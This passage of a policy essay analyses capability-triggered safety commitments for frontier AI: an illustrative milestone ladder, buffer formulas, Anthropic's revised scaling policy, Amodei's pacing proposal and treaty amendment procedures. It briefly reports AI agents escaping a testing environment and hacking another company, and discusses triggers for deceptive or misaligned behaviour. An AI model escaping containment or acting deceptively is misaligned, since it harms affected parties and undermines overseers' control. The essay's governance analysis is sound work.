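The ladder below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It reuses the simulated 32-step network attack, the rate-of-progress test and the EU Code's ten-person team of attackers.

| | Milestone 1: part of an attack | Milestone 2: a whole attack | Milestone 3: faster AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model completes 20 of the 32 steps unaided in at least one of 50 attempts | The model completes all 32 steps unaided in at least one of 50 attempts | The developer's models improve at twice their earlier rate for six months, and AI help is a likely cause |
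| Safeguards | Misuse filters, and a funded plan for meeting milestone 2 | Access only for customers whose identity the company has checked; weights protected against a ten-person professional team | Human approval of every large training run; monitoring of all internal use; weights protected against foreign intelligence services |
| Proof | An outside laboratory repeats the test and tries to get round the filters | Outside attackers spend 20 business days trying to beat the safeguards, and fail | Independent experts accept a safety case |
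| Deadline | 30 days after the first positive test | Before anyone outside the testing team uses the model | Before the newest model works on its successor |
| If the proof fails | No new customers until the model passes | No release, and no internal use except for tests and repairs | No training of more capable models, though safety work may continue |

Suppose a developer's model completes 22 steps of the attack in January. By late February the developer needs working filters and a plan. In June its next model completes the whole attack twice in 50 attempts. Outside attackers start work in July, and on the ninth day they open an account with a stolen passport. The developer repairs its identity checks, and the attackers get another 20 business days to try again. If they fail this time, the model goes on sale in September, several weeks late. A developer that expects this will test its own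 identity checks before the attackers start.

Negotiators are most likely to leave out the last row. By the time a model fails, its developer has paid for the training and may have promised the model to customers. If officials have to invent a penalty at that point, they will be bargaining with a company that has a lot to lose. Applying a consequence will be easier if everyone accepted it when no particular model was at stake.

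The milestone system also needs a rule for when examiners take too long to decide. A government could hire too few examiners to get its own companies approved if delay counted as approval, or to block a foreign rival if delay counted as refusal. One solution is to let a developer go to an accredited laboratory in another country after, say, 40 business days without a decision.

Milestone 3 may already be close. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* describes a review in which METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI assistance explained much of the increase. If that pace lasted six months, Anthropic would have to produce a kind of safety case that nobody yet knows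 how to make convincing.

Governments unwilling to order a halt could choose a milder consequence. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also call for thresholds for automated research. Once a company exceeded one, the government would offer it incentives to shift resources from the riskiest work to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Companies would resist this less than a ban, but a company far enough ahead might refuse the incentives.

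### Leaving a safety margin

These safeguards take months to build, so if a developer starts only when a model crosses the tripwire, the dangerous model will exist without them in the meantime. Tests can also understate what a model can do, because someone may later find a better way to prompt it or give it better tools. The Carnegie Endowment paper therefore recommends a buffer, with the safeguards coming into force when tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

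For an ability that grows by regular doublings, negotiators can estimate how wide the buffer should be:

Warning level = tripwire ÷ 2^((b + t) / d)

Here b is the number of months needed to build the safeguards, t is the number of months between tests, and d is the doubling time in months. Suppose the tripwire is a model that can handle 40-hour tasks, the safeguards take six months to build, and the developer tests every two months. If the task length doubles every four months, the exponent is (6 + 2)/4 = 2, and the developer has to start building the safeguards when its model can handle 10-hour tasks. If it doubles every seven months, the developer can wait until about 18 hours. Fist and colleagues put the doubling time for cybersecurity at five months, which gives about 13 hours.

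Infrequent testing requires a much larger buffer. If a developer tested only once a year and the ability doubled every four months, the warning level would fall to about 1.8 hours. Leading models passed that level long ago, so in practice the safeguards would have to be permanent. The same problem arises if a company goes straight from a model that handles 8-hour tasks to one that handles 64-hour tasks, with no model in between to test. Officials would then have to rely on tests of the partly trained model, or on the forecast that Belfield wants companies to submit before training.

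If progress slows, a developer with a wide buffer might pay for years of protection that its models don't need. But some safeguards, above all strong security for model weights, help against several dangers at once, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Negotiators can reasonably demand those early and leave narrower ones, such as customer identity checks, for a later milestone.

### How the companies' promises have fared

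METR compared the published safety policies of twelve companies in 2025. Nine set thresholds, nine said the company would halt deployment if its safeguards were inadequate, and eight said it would halt development. The Seoul commitments had asked for all three, so each was missing from at least a quarter of the policies. METR counted only what the policies said, and companies can change their policies.

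Anthropic's policy ties safeguards to its models' abilities. The first version, in September 2023, modelled its safety levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The company promised to pause training or deployment if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A second version in October 2024 kept that promise and set out more clearly which abilities required which safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections under the policy for Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. About a week earlier, though, it had narrowed its security promise to exclude threats from some insiders with access to systems that handle the model's weights.

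In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the central promise. Anthropic would now delay development only if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It replaced the old rule with a public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks its models pose.

The company had several reasons. Its tests often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments had not followed with rules of their own. Some of the safeguards it had promised for more capable models, such as security strong enough to stop an attack by a state, were probably beyond any single company. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

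Chris Painter of METR worried that without firm lines the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Other critics pointed out that Anthropic could have foreseen competition in 2023, and that a promise to stop is worth little if it lapses when rivals continue. The criticism has continued. Sukheja reports in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies* that in October Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed nine actions from the previous year that he thought undermined Anthropic's safety commitments.

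Companies can have good reason to revise their frameworks often. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compares early commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases rough and then improves. He suggests that critics focus less on the frameworks' lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise them and whether they settle the questions they listed as open. Anthropic revises its policy often, but that is a good sign only if the revisions make the policy work better, and version 3.0 gave up on the hardest part.

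Anthropic was right that stopping alone might achieve little. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not, in the long run, stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He suggested an escape clause that would let companies drop a commitment if someone who wasn't keeping to it came close to building a more capable model. A company with such a clause stays bound until it announces that the condition has been met, and others can dispute the announcement. Under version 3.0, by contrast, the duty to delay depends from the start on the company's own view of its lead. A treaty with an escape clause should require any state that invokes it to publish its evidence.

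### Retroactive commitments

If companies can rewrite a promise before it binds them, one response is to hold them to the promises they would have made earlier. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical commitment written in 2020, under which companies would pause if AI behaved in a way that looked deceptive or misaligned, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. AI models have since done all of this or come close. The essay argues that nobody knows which safeguards would be adequate, so companies should pause now.

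The argument's weakness is that it relies on triggers chosen in hindsight. Someone else could imagine a 2020 commitment to pause when AI caused a mass-casualty attack, and conclude that AI development can continue. The triggers are also crude. "Some degree" of agency describes software that books a restaurant table, so a company that stopped there would have done so over something harmless. It would also have lost the chance to study more capable models, from which researchers have since learned a good deal about safety.

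The essay still helps counter the habit of treating alarming results as normal once they have occurred. A fairer version would ask what harm each old trigger was meant to warn of and whether anyone has since found a safeguard. The agency trigger fails this test because acting as an agent is not a harm. The containment trigger passes because people cared about escapes in toy tests as a sign that real ones might follow, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents left a testing environment and hacked another company. That is a good reason to require proof of containment before further tests of that kind, but it doesn't by itself justify stopping all AI development.

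Promises companies have made are better evidence than hypothetical ones. Anthropic's 2023 policy is public and dated, so anyone can ask whether it would have required the company to pause. Governments could make this routine by making any developer that weakens its policy publish what the old version would have required for its current models.

### Amodei's proposals and the recent pauses

The latest proposals come from the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the five principles he wants in an American law. The law would bind only frontier companies. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block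 training, internal use or release. Evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees, an arrangement similar to bank supervision.

Amodei also wants to limit how fast AI can help build its successors. For 60 to 90 days, a much more capable new model could not help develop the next frontier models, though it could do safety work. An agency could extend this period. Regulators would also block models that passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei gives no values for these thresholds and would let a qualified agency set them.

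A waiting period alone requires no proof, so a developer could comply by doing nothing for 60 days, unless the agency used its power to extend the wait. "Much more capable" also needs a numerical definition, because a company that improved its models in small steps might never have to wait. The rule on thresholds is closer to an if-then commitment, and the wait would be more useful if examiners used it to check the proof.

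In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that the duties would constrain companies. He expects that a reluctant company could easily game a risk report and that tests alone wouldn't force anyone to act. He adds that the companies have not given outside evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

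Anthropic has begun to apply parts of the plan to itself. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety work. In a trial, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. OpenAI had paused earlier, in September, and The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes Anthropic's delay as echoing recent ones at OpenAI.

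Outsiders can't check much of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The company alone decides when its security is good enough and where safety research ends and capability research begins. The post accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because the prospectus for its share sale had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would be legally risky. If Anthropic had published its conditions for restarting and let an outside laboratory confirm that they were met, the delay would have been a small working example of an if-then commitment.

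### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Delaying one training run does little to slow AI as a whole when other research continues. But the estimate doesn't account for what Anthropic did with the time. Six weeks spent making model weights harder to steal could be worthwhile even if the delay barely slowed AI progress.

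The waiting period would do more, because it applies again with every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds the waiting period to the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Both delays are shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

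The delay is short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose they work 3 times as fast with the new model as they would without AI, and 2.5 times as fast with the old one. In 60 days with the old model, they do 150 days' worth of unaided work instead of 180. They then make up the missing 30 days' worth in 10 days with the new model. Each 60-day wait therefore delays them by only 10 days, and the waits for about a dozen new models would delay them by four months in total.

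The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei's plan is a step in the right direction but doesn't go far enough. Lifland (2026), writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. Some politicians want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

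Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that moderate delays carry less of this risk than many people assume. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't closely follow American ones. Holding finished models back for longer tests would give Chinese laboratories less to copy. But Amodei's wait would limit the use of AI in research, which would use up part of the American lead, though probably not all of it.

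### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that these costs would be too high for the many small custom models that businesses use.

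Fixed costs favour large companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million. Amodei would therefore exempt smaller companies from his law. He also wants to keep companies liable for the harm they cause and to leave states free to pass stricter rules in most areas, which a company seeking protection from competitors would be unlikely to request. But the exemption has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models that people can download and alter.

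In September, Sacks had instead told Anthropic and OpenAI that they held a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission, in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Anthropic has since done so for six weeks. But the two companies lead their rivals by only months, and Amodei argues that one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. Sacks also told the two companies to agree not to build superintelligence, while mocking the idea that they needed relief from antitrust law. But an agreement between two dominant competitors to hold back a product is the sort of deal that antitrust authorities investigate.

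When Sacks made a similar accusation in 2025, Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders were sincere. Sincere people can still write rules that happen to suit them, so it is more useful to look at whom the rules would burden. The ladder above could meet much of Sacks's objection if its duties depended on a model's abilities and a business that adapted a model could rely on the proof the original developer had already given. The business would then need only a short test to show that it hadn't removed the safeguards or added a dangerous ability.

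## Keeping the requirements current

Every milestone in such a ladder includes numbers, such as 20 steps of an attack, 50 attempts or six months of faster progress. Negotiators choose these for the models they know, so they also need a way to change them later without renegotiating and re-ratifying the whole agreement.

### The arithmetic of delay

The UN panel's estimate that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in length every four to seven months comes from one study, cited in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). If that length doubles every d months and a rule goes unchanged for m months, then:

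Growth in task length = 2^(m/d)

| Months without a change | Growth if length doubles every 7 months | Growth if length doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 24 | 11 times | 64 times |
| 36 | 35 times | 512 times |

Officials who revise a rule every 24 months would therefore face models that can handle tasks 11 to 64 times longer than models could at the previous revision. If they revised it every six months, the tasks would be 1.8 to 2.8 times longer.

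The delay includes both the interval between reviews and the time each change takes to come into force. Suppose officials review a threshold every January and each change takes effect in July. Just before the next change applies, the evidence behind the current number is 18 months old, and task length has grown 6 to 23 times. Shortening the procedure from six months to three would reduce that age to 15 months, as would holding reviews every nine months.

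This growth makes some rules more outdated than others. A training-compute threshold weakens as methods improve, but a threshold defined by an ability, such as carrying out a whole cyberattack unaided, will still describe the same ability in 2028. The requirements around that threshold still become outdated as models reach the maximum score on the tests, attackers learn to beat the required safeguards, and leading models pass the highest milestone before anyone has written the next one.

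The estimate also covers only certain software tasks, and METR (2026) found task lengths 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on sight. Growth in task length also doesn't measure growth in danger, least of all for biological weapons.

The measurements are also rough. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* labels everything above 16 hours unreliable with the group's current tasks. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut some recent scores by up to 20%. Although that is a large error for a single score, it matters little for planning because it equals about one or two months of progress at these doubling times.

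A bigger uncertainty is whether the doubling time will hold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR estimates the recent speed-up at Anthropic at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence range of 1.5 to 2.8. If growth in task length sped up by the same factor, the doubling time would fall from seven months to 3.7, and task length would grow about 91-fold over 24 months instead of 11-fold. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that METR found no convincing evidence of bottlenecks that would slow progress over the next year.

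In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam draws the opposite conclusion from data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own work. He argues that real tasks are messier than test tasks, and that the length of task OpenAI's models could complete in-house 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts had implied. His objection matters less here than for predictions about when AI will do whole jobs, because even if useful task length doubled only once a year, it would still grow fourfold over a 24-month cycle. Negotiators shouldn't build a single doubling time into a treaty, but they can be fairly sure that a two-year cycle is too long.

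### How other treaties change their technical rules

Diplomats have faced this problem before, with chemicals, ships and aircraft. The table compares five procedures for changing a technical rule without a new treaty.

| Regime | Who decides, and by what majority | Can a state opt out? | Real case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone (Montreal Protocol adjustments) | All parties, by consensus or, failing that, two-thirds, including most developing and most other countries | No | Earlier end to HCFC gases | 14 months from proposal |
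| Ships (SOLAS convention) | A committee or conference, by two-thirds, unless enough states object | Yes, by objecting in time | Security code for ships and ports | 31 months from the request for a review |
| Aircraft (Chicago Convention annexes) | An elected council, by two-thirds, unless most states disapprove | Yes, by filing a "difference" | Tracking airliners every 15 minutes | 54 months from the first special meeting |
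| Chemical weapons (schedules of the convention) | An executive council recommends, and silence approves. After an objection, all parties decide, by two-thirds if they can't reach consensus | No | Novichok nerve agents | 20 months from proposal |
| Export controls (Wassenaar Arrangement) | All members, by consensus | In effect, since each state writes its own law | Hacking software | From agreement, 1 year in the EU and 8 in the United States |

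The *Montreal Protocol* (1987) phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can change the timetable for a chemical it already lists by adjustment, but they need an amendment to add a new one. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the UN circulates the decision (Article 2(9), UNEP text). An amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The parties agreed the Beijing Amendment in 1999, for example, but it came into force only in 2002 (United Nations).

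The parties to the Montreal Protocol used the quicker route to speed up the phase-out of HCFCs, a family of gases used mainly in refrigeration. On 14 March 2007, the United States proposed bringing the phase-out forward by ten years, according to *Montreal Protocol Amendments* by the U.S. Department of State, EPA and NOAA. The parties agreed on a faster timetable that September in UNEP's *Decision XIX/6*. It became binding on all of them on 14 May 2008, 14 months after the proposal (IISD, 2008).

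Those 14 months were close to the minimum, because the protocol also requires six months' notice before the meeting where parties vote. The eight months between the decision and its entry into force were also normal. The depositary set the same gap in the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) for changes that the parties had agreed in December 1995. So a treaty with a "six-month" clause can take more than a year to update, and in 14 months the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow by a factor of 4 to 11.

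SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, uses tacit acceptance, in which silence counts as consent. States adopt a change by a two-thirds vote and set a deadline for objections. The change fails only if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the assembly of the UN's shipping agency called for a security review that November. A conference adopted a new security code in December 2002, and it took effect in July 2004. If an AI agreement used the same test with computing power in place of tonnage, the United States could block any change alone with its 75% share.

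International aviation rules give countries more freedom. A country that can't or won't follow a standard tells ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, how its own practice differs. ICAO held a special meeting in May 2014, two months after Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared. In November 2015 its council told airlines to track aircraft over the oceans at least every 15 minutes, but gave them until November 2018 to comply, 54 months after the meeting. Even at the slower doubling rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 210 times in that period.

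In aviation, filing a difference from an international standard does little damage because other countries can see it and turn the filing country's aircraft away. But an AI model running in a country that had filed a difference could still reach users and targets anywhere. An AI agreement could let states depart from its thresholds only by setting stricter ones, while giving poorer countries more time to meet duties such as reporting.

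When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had never changed its lists of controlled chemicals. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition that October. The parties approved a version of it in November 2019, and it took effect in June 2020. Even without objections, the procedure could have taken 14 months, because the treaty allows 60 days for the secretariat's evaluation, 90 for the executive council's review, 90 for objections and 180 before the change applies.

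The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology, and any one of them can veto a change. In December 2013 they agreed to control certain hacking software. The EU applied the change a year later, but American security researchers protested that the draft American rule would stop them sharing information about software flaws. The United States renegotiated the wording, and its rule took effect only in March 2022. Russia is a member, and since its invasion of Ukraine some governments have stopped waiting for consensus. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment alongside like-minded countries.

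In the ozone, shipping, aviation and chemical weapons cases, states took 6 to 18 months to agree on a change, before any waiting period began. Tacit acceptance avoids the years that ratification takes, but it doesn't shorten these negotiations. To shorten them, negotiators would have to agree in advance on what evidence justifies a change.

### Who can amend today's AI rules

The European Commission has the strongest power of this kind. Article 51 of the AI Act lets it change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary law, when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. With a few months for drafting and consultation, the process could take well under a year.

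The threshold is still where lawmakers set it in 2024, so the Commission has not yet used this power. The Commission has some reason to hesitate, since lowering the threshold would bring in more companies while the EU is trying to lighten its rules, and raising it would exempt some whose models may be dangerous. It can also designate individual models separately, which makes changing the threshold less urgent. But a quick procedure does little to keep the requirements current if the official in charge gains nothing by starting it.

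California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", but the department cannot change them itself. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. If legislators accepted its advice as quickly as they passed SB 53, a new compute threshold could apply in January 2028, more than two years after they wrote the old one. New York's RAISE Act sets up an office in the state's financial regulator that will publish yearly reports, but the act itself sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so changing it would normally take another vote in the legislature.

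Standards bodies are slower still. ISO, which writes AI standards jointly with the IEC, says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. Over three years, task length would grow 35 to 512 times. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for the AI Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the first of the main drafts didn't go out for public comment until October 2025. Tanner and colleagues describe a 16-month delay to high-risk duties, and the missing standards were one of the Commission's reasons for it.

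Standards bodies are slow because they seek consensus among national delegations, and that consensus is why companies in many countries trust the result. But a duty to test dangerous models is needed sooner. Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice in under ten months, with around a thousand participants. An international scheme could start with a similar code and replace parts of it as formal standards are completed. A three-year process is fast enough for subjects that change slowly, such as how to protect a data centre, but too slow for setting the pass marks for hacking tests.

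### Building revision into the agreement

Most of the regimes above separate a stable main text from a technical annex. In an AI agreement, the main text could contain the duties to test, protect, report and stop if the proof fails, and only a full amendment could change them. The annex could set the thresholds, approved tests, number of attempts and token budgets. Deciding where to put new dangers is harder. If negotiators followed the ozone model strictly, adding harmful manipulation to the list would take years of ratification. They could instead let parties add a danger to the annex by a larger majority, say three-quarters, and keep a two-thirds majority for changing numbers.

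Fixed review dates stop officials from putting off decisions. If parties reviewed the annex every six months, voted within two months of a proposal and waited three more before the change applied, the evidence behind a change would be at most 11 months old when it took effect. In 11 months, the length of tasks that models can handle grows 3 to 7 times. To allow for sevenfold growth, officials who want a rule in place before models can handle 40-hour tasks should start writing it when the best model can handle tasks of about 6 hours. The reviews would also need a steady supply of evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will follow its *Preliminary Report* with another only in time for the May 2027 dialogue, although it publishes briefs in between. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate each model, so testing is unlikely to delay reviews unless someone has to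 build harder tests first.

Some events should prompt a review before the next scheduled date. A review could start automatically when three developers pass the top milestone, when leading models score above 90% on an approved test, or when a model escapes from a test environment. The HCFC decision was partly a response of this kind. IISD linked it to rising production in developing countries, which another treaty's subsidies had unintentionally encouraged. Each trigger should be a fact that a single laboratory can establish. If starting a review required a majority, a state with something to hide could spend months recruiting allies to oppose it.

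Indexing goes further by having a formula adjust the threshold. To index a training-compute threshold, drafters first have to decide what it is for. If it should keep covering models with the same ability, it has to fall, from 10²⁵ FLOP to 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years at the usual threefold annual rate. If it should cover only the few leading developers, it has to rise with their budgets. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, it would reach 1.6 × 10²⁶ after two years, 144 times the threshold under the first formula.

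A formula can also use the wrong rate. If efficiency improved sixfold a year while the index assumed threefold, the threshold would be four times too high after two years. Indexing therefore suits the simple compute filter, with a person checking the rate at each review. It doesn't suit the pass mark on a test for dangerous abilities, because a formula can't determine how much risk people will accept.

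Emergency powers allow requirements to change in the weeks before a review can finish. On 22 February 2016, ICAO's council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft because they could start fires that the aircraft's systems could not put out. The ban took effect 39 days later. An AI body could have a similar power, for example to make developers suspend a type of test after an AI system escapes. This power would be harder to abuse if the body could only tighten requirements, and if each measure expired within 90 days unless the parties confirmed it. Without a time limit, an emergency measure can last much longer than planned. ICAO called the battery ban temporary and expected a new packaging standard by 2018, but the ban stayed in force for years after that.

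Expiry dates apply the same discipline to ordinary rules, because a number lapses unless somebody renews it. If the duty disappears when the number lapses, states that dislike it only have to delay renewal. If a stricter default takes over, states that want more caution gain the advantage and may refuse a reasonable renewal.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers this choice for a more radical design, in which AI chips would enforce the agreed rules themselves. Its options include updates that expire, longer lifetimes when parties disagree, and a baseline set of rules as a fallback. For an agreement on paper, the simplest fallback is probably to keep the last agreed number for a limited time while an outside panel proposes a new one. Neither side would gain much by stalling, though an old compute threshold would keep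 weakening in the meantime.

### When to loosen or end the rules

Negotiators give most of their attention to tightening requirements, but a government will hesitate to accept a strict rule if it can't see how the rule might end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined the exit clauses of nine treaties, including those on nuclear arms, biological weapons, climate and ozone. None of the treaties named a goal that would end the whole treaty once the parties reached it. The clauses mostly covered states that wanted to leave early.

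Finke assumes an agreement between NATO members and China that caps the computing power used to train an AI model. He grades seven approaches to setting a relaxation condition, which is a condition for raising the cap. He gives the most weight to accuracy, meaning that the condition is met only when the danger has really fallen. Sovereignty, verifiability and precedent follow in that order.

| Approach to relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Respect for sovereignty | Precedent |
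|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Agree now to set the condition later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

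Progress in safety is the only approach that scores high on accuracy, but it is hard to define. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers. Nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people beat all ten within five days. If governments had relaxed a rule because of the first result, they would have done so too soon. A test for relaxing a rule should therefore require the model to withstand months of public attacks, with prizes for those that succeed.

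Finke's high mark for verifying an absence of incidents looks generous. He cites one database with 370 incidents in 2025, while the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), using an OECD monitor, counts more than 7,900 in 2024. With a gap that large, the choice of database could decide the outcome. Finke also points out that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose, and that a quiet period under restrictions doesn't prove that AI would be safe without them.

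He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the agreement, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on these conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. In theory this would give the others time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

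It is sensible to settle the conditions after the limits are in place, because nobody can write good conditions yet. The deadline is a weaker idea, because extending the cap requires agreement and a state that wanted it to end could refuse. Companies could also stockpile chips in the fifth year, a danger Finke recognises. It would be safer for the cap to continue until the parties adopt conditions, and a state that finds this intolerable could withdraw.

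A fixed cap also becomes less strict over time, even if no one votes to change it. Finke accepts that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI under the cap. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, then after five years a training run at the cap could achieve what would have taken 243 times as much compute at the start. Research might slow under the cap, which would reduce that figure. Parties should decide at the outset whether they want to hold the level of risk steady, because they would still have to lower the cap regularly to do so.

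Graded requirements also need rules for relaxing them. A requirement may be worth dropping because defenders have closed the weakness it guarded against, because a test has turned out not to predict harm, or because a safeguard achieves nothing. Ozone negotiators relaxed requirements on a small scale in Quito in 2018, when they allowed developed countries small amounts of HCFCs for a few extra uses, such as servicing fire-protection equipment, for which substitutes weren't ready.

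Governments should relax requirements in order of how easily they could reverse a mistake. If they moved from monthly to quarterly tests and this went badly, they could bring the monthly tests back. But if they dropped the security rules for model weights and a thief copied a model, no later rule could recover the copy. So officials could relax testing schedules by the ordinary majority and try looser customer checks for six months, but require much stronger evidence before relaxing weight security.

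If every rule were hard to loosen, states would fight every early threshold for fear of being stuck with it. But some rules are already easy to loosen. The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act but only about eight months to postpone its duties for high-risk systems. Companies lobby for relief as soon as a duty costs them money, while the people it protects may never know it exists. Anyone who proposes to loosen a rule could therefore be required to publish the test results that justify the change, as they would for a proposal to tighten one.

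### Sovereignty, capture and legal certainty

A government may object to being bound by a number it voted against. The ozone parties faced this complaint early. Adjustments originally needed the support of countries that together accounted for at least half of total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured the biggest users. The London Amendment, whose text UNEP publishes, replaced this rule with a requirement for separate majorities of developing countries and of all other parties. An AI agreement could likewise require a majority of the states that host frontier developers and a majority of those that don't. But if there were only two or three host states, the first requirement would give each of them close to a veto.

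National courts may also resist. In 2006 a US appeals court held that some decisions by parties to the ozone treaty about exemptions for a pesticide were political commitments, not law that US courts could enforce. Governments can reduce this risk by having their legislatures approve the amending procedure in advance, with clear limits on what the annex may change. A state would keep its right to refuse anything beyond those limits. It would also keep its right to withdraw, which may be the most important reassurance for a government that doubts the whole project.

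Revising requirements more often increases the risk of regulatory capture, because a large company can send experts to every meeting and a small country can't. The United Nations report describes an existing imbalance in which the companies under evaluation largely design the methods, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Revising less often wouldn't solve this, since an outdated rule can suit a company just as well. It would be more useful to let companies comment but not vote, publish the evidence for every proposal, and have an independent laboratory repeat the decisive tests. Richer members could also pay for experts to represent countries that have none.

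Companies also need to know which rules will apply to a model that takes many months to train. Since 2016, shipping regulators have responded to a similar complaint by trying to bring SOLAS changes into force only once every four years. That interval would be too long for AI, because even at the slower rate task length would grow more than a hundredfold between changes. AI regulators could instead let a developer finish a training run under the thresholds in force when it began, if the developer gave notice beforehand and no emergency measure applied. The developer would still have to add any newly required safeguards before releasing the model or using it widely inside the company.

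Much of the uncertainty would disappear if the annex listed the next two or three milestones in advance, with the duties at each. A company planning a model wouldn't know when it would cross the next milestone, but it would know what it had to build before then. Officials would still have to adjust the tests and pass marks, but they would make most changes to milestones that no model had yet reached, when no company had a finished product at stake.

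## Checking that milestones are reported and requirements met

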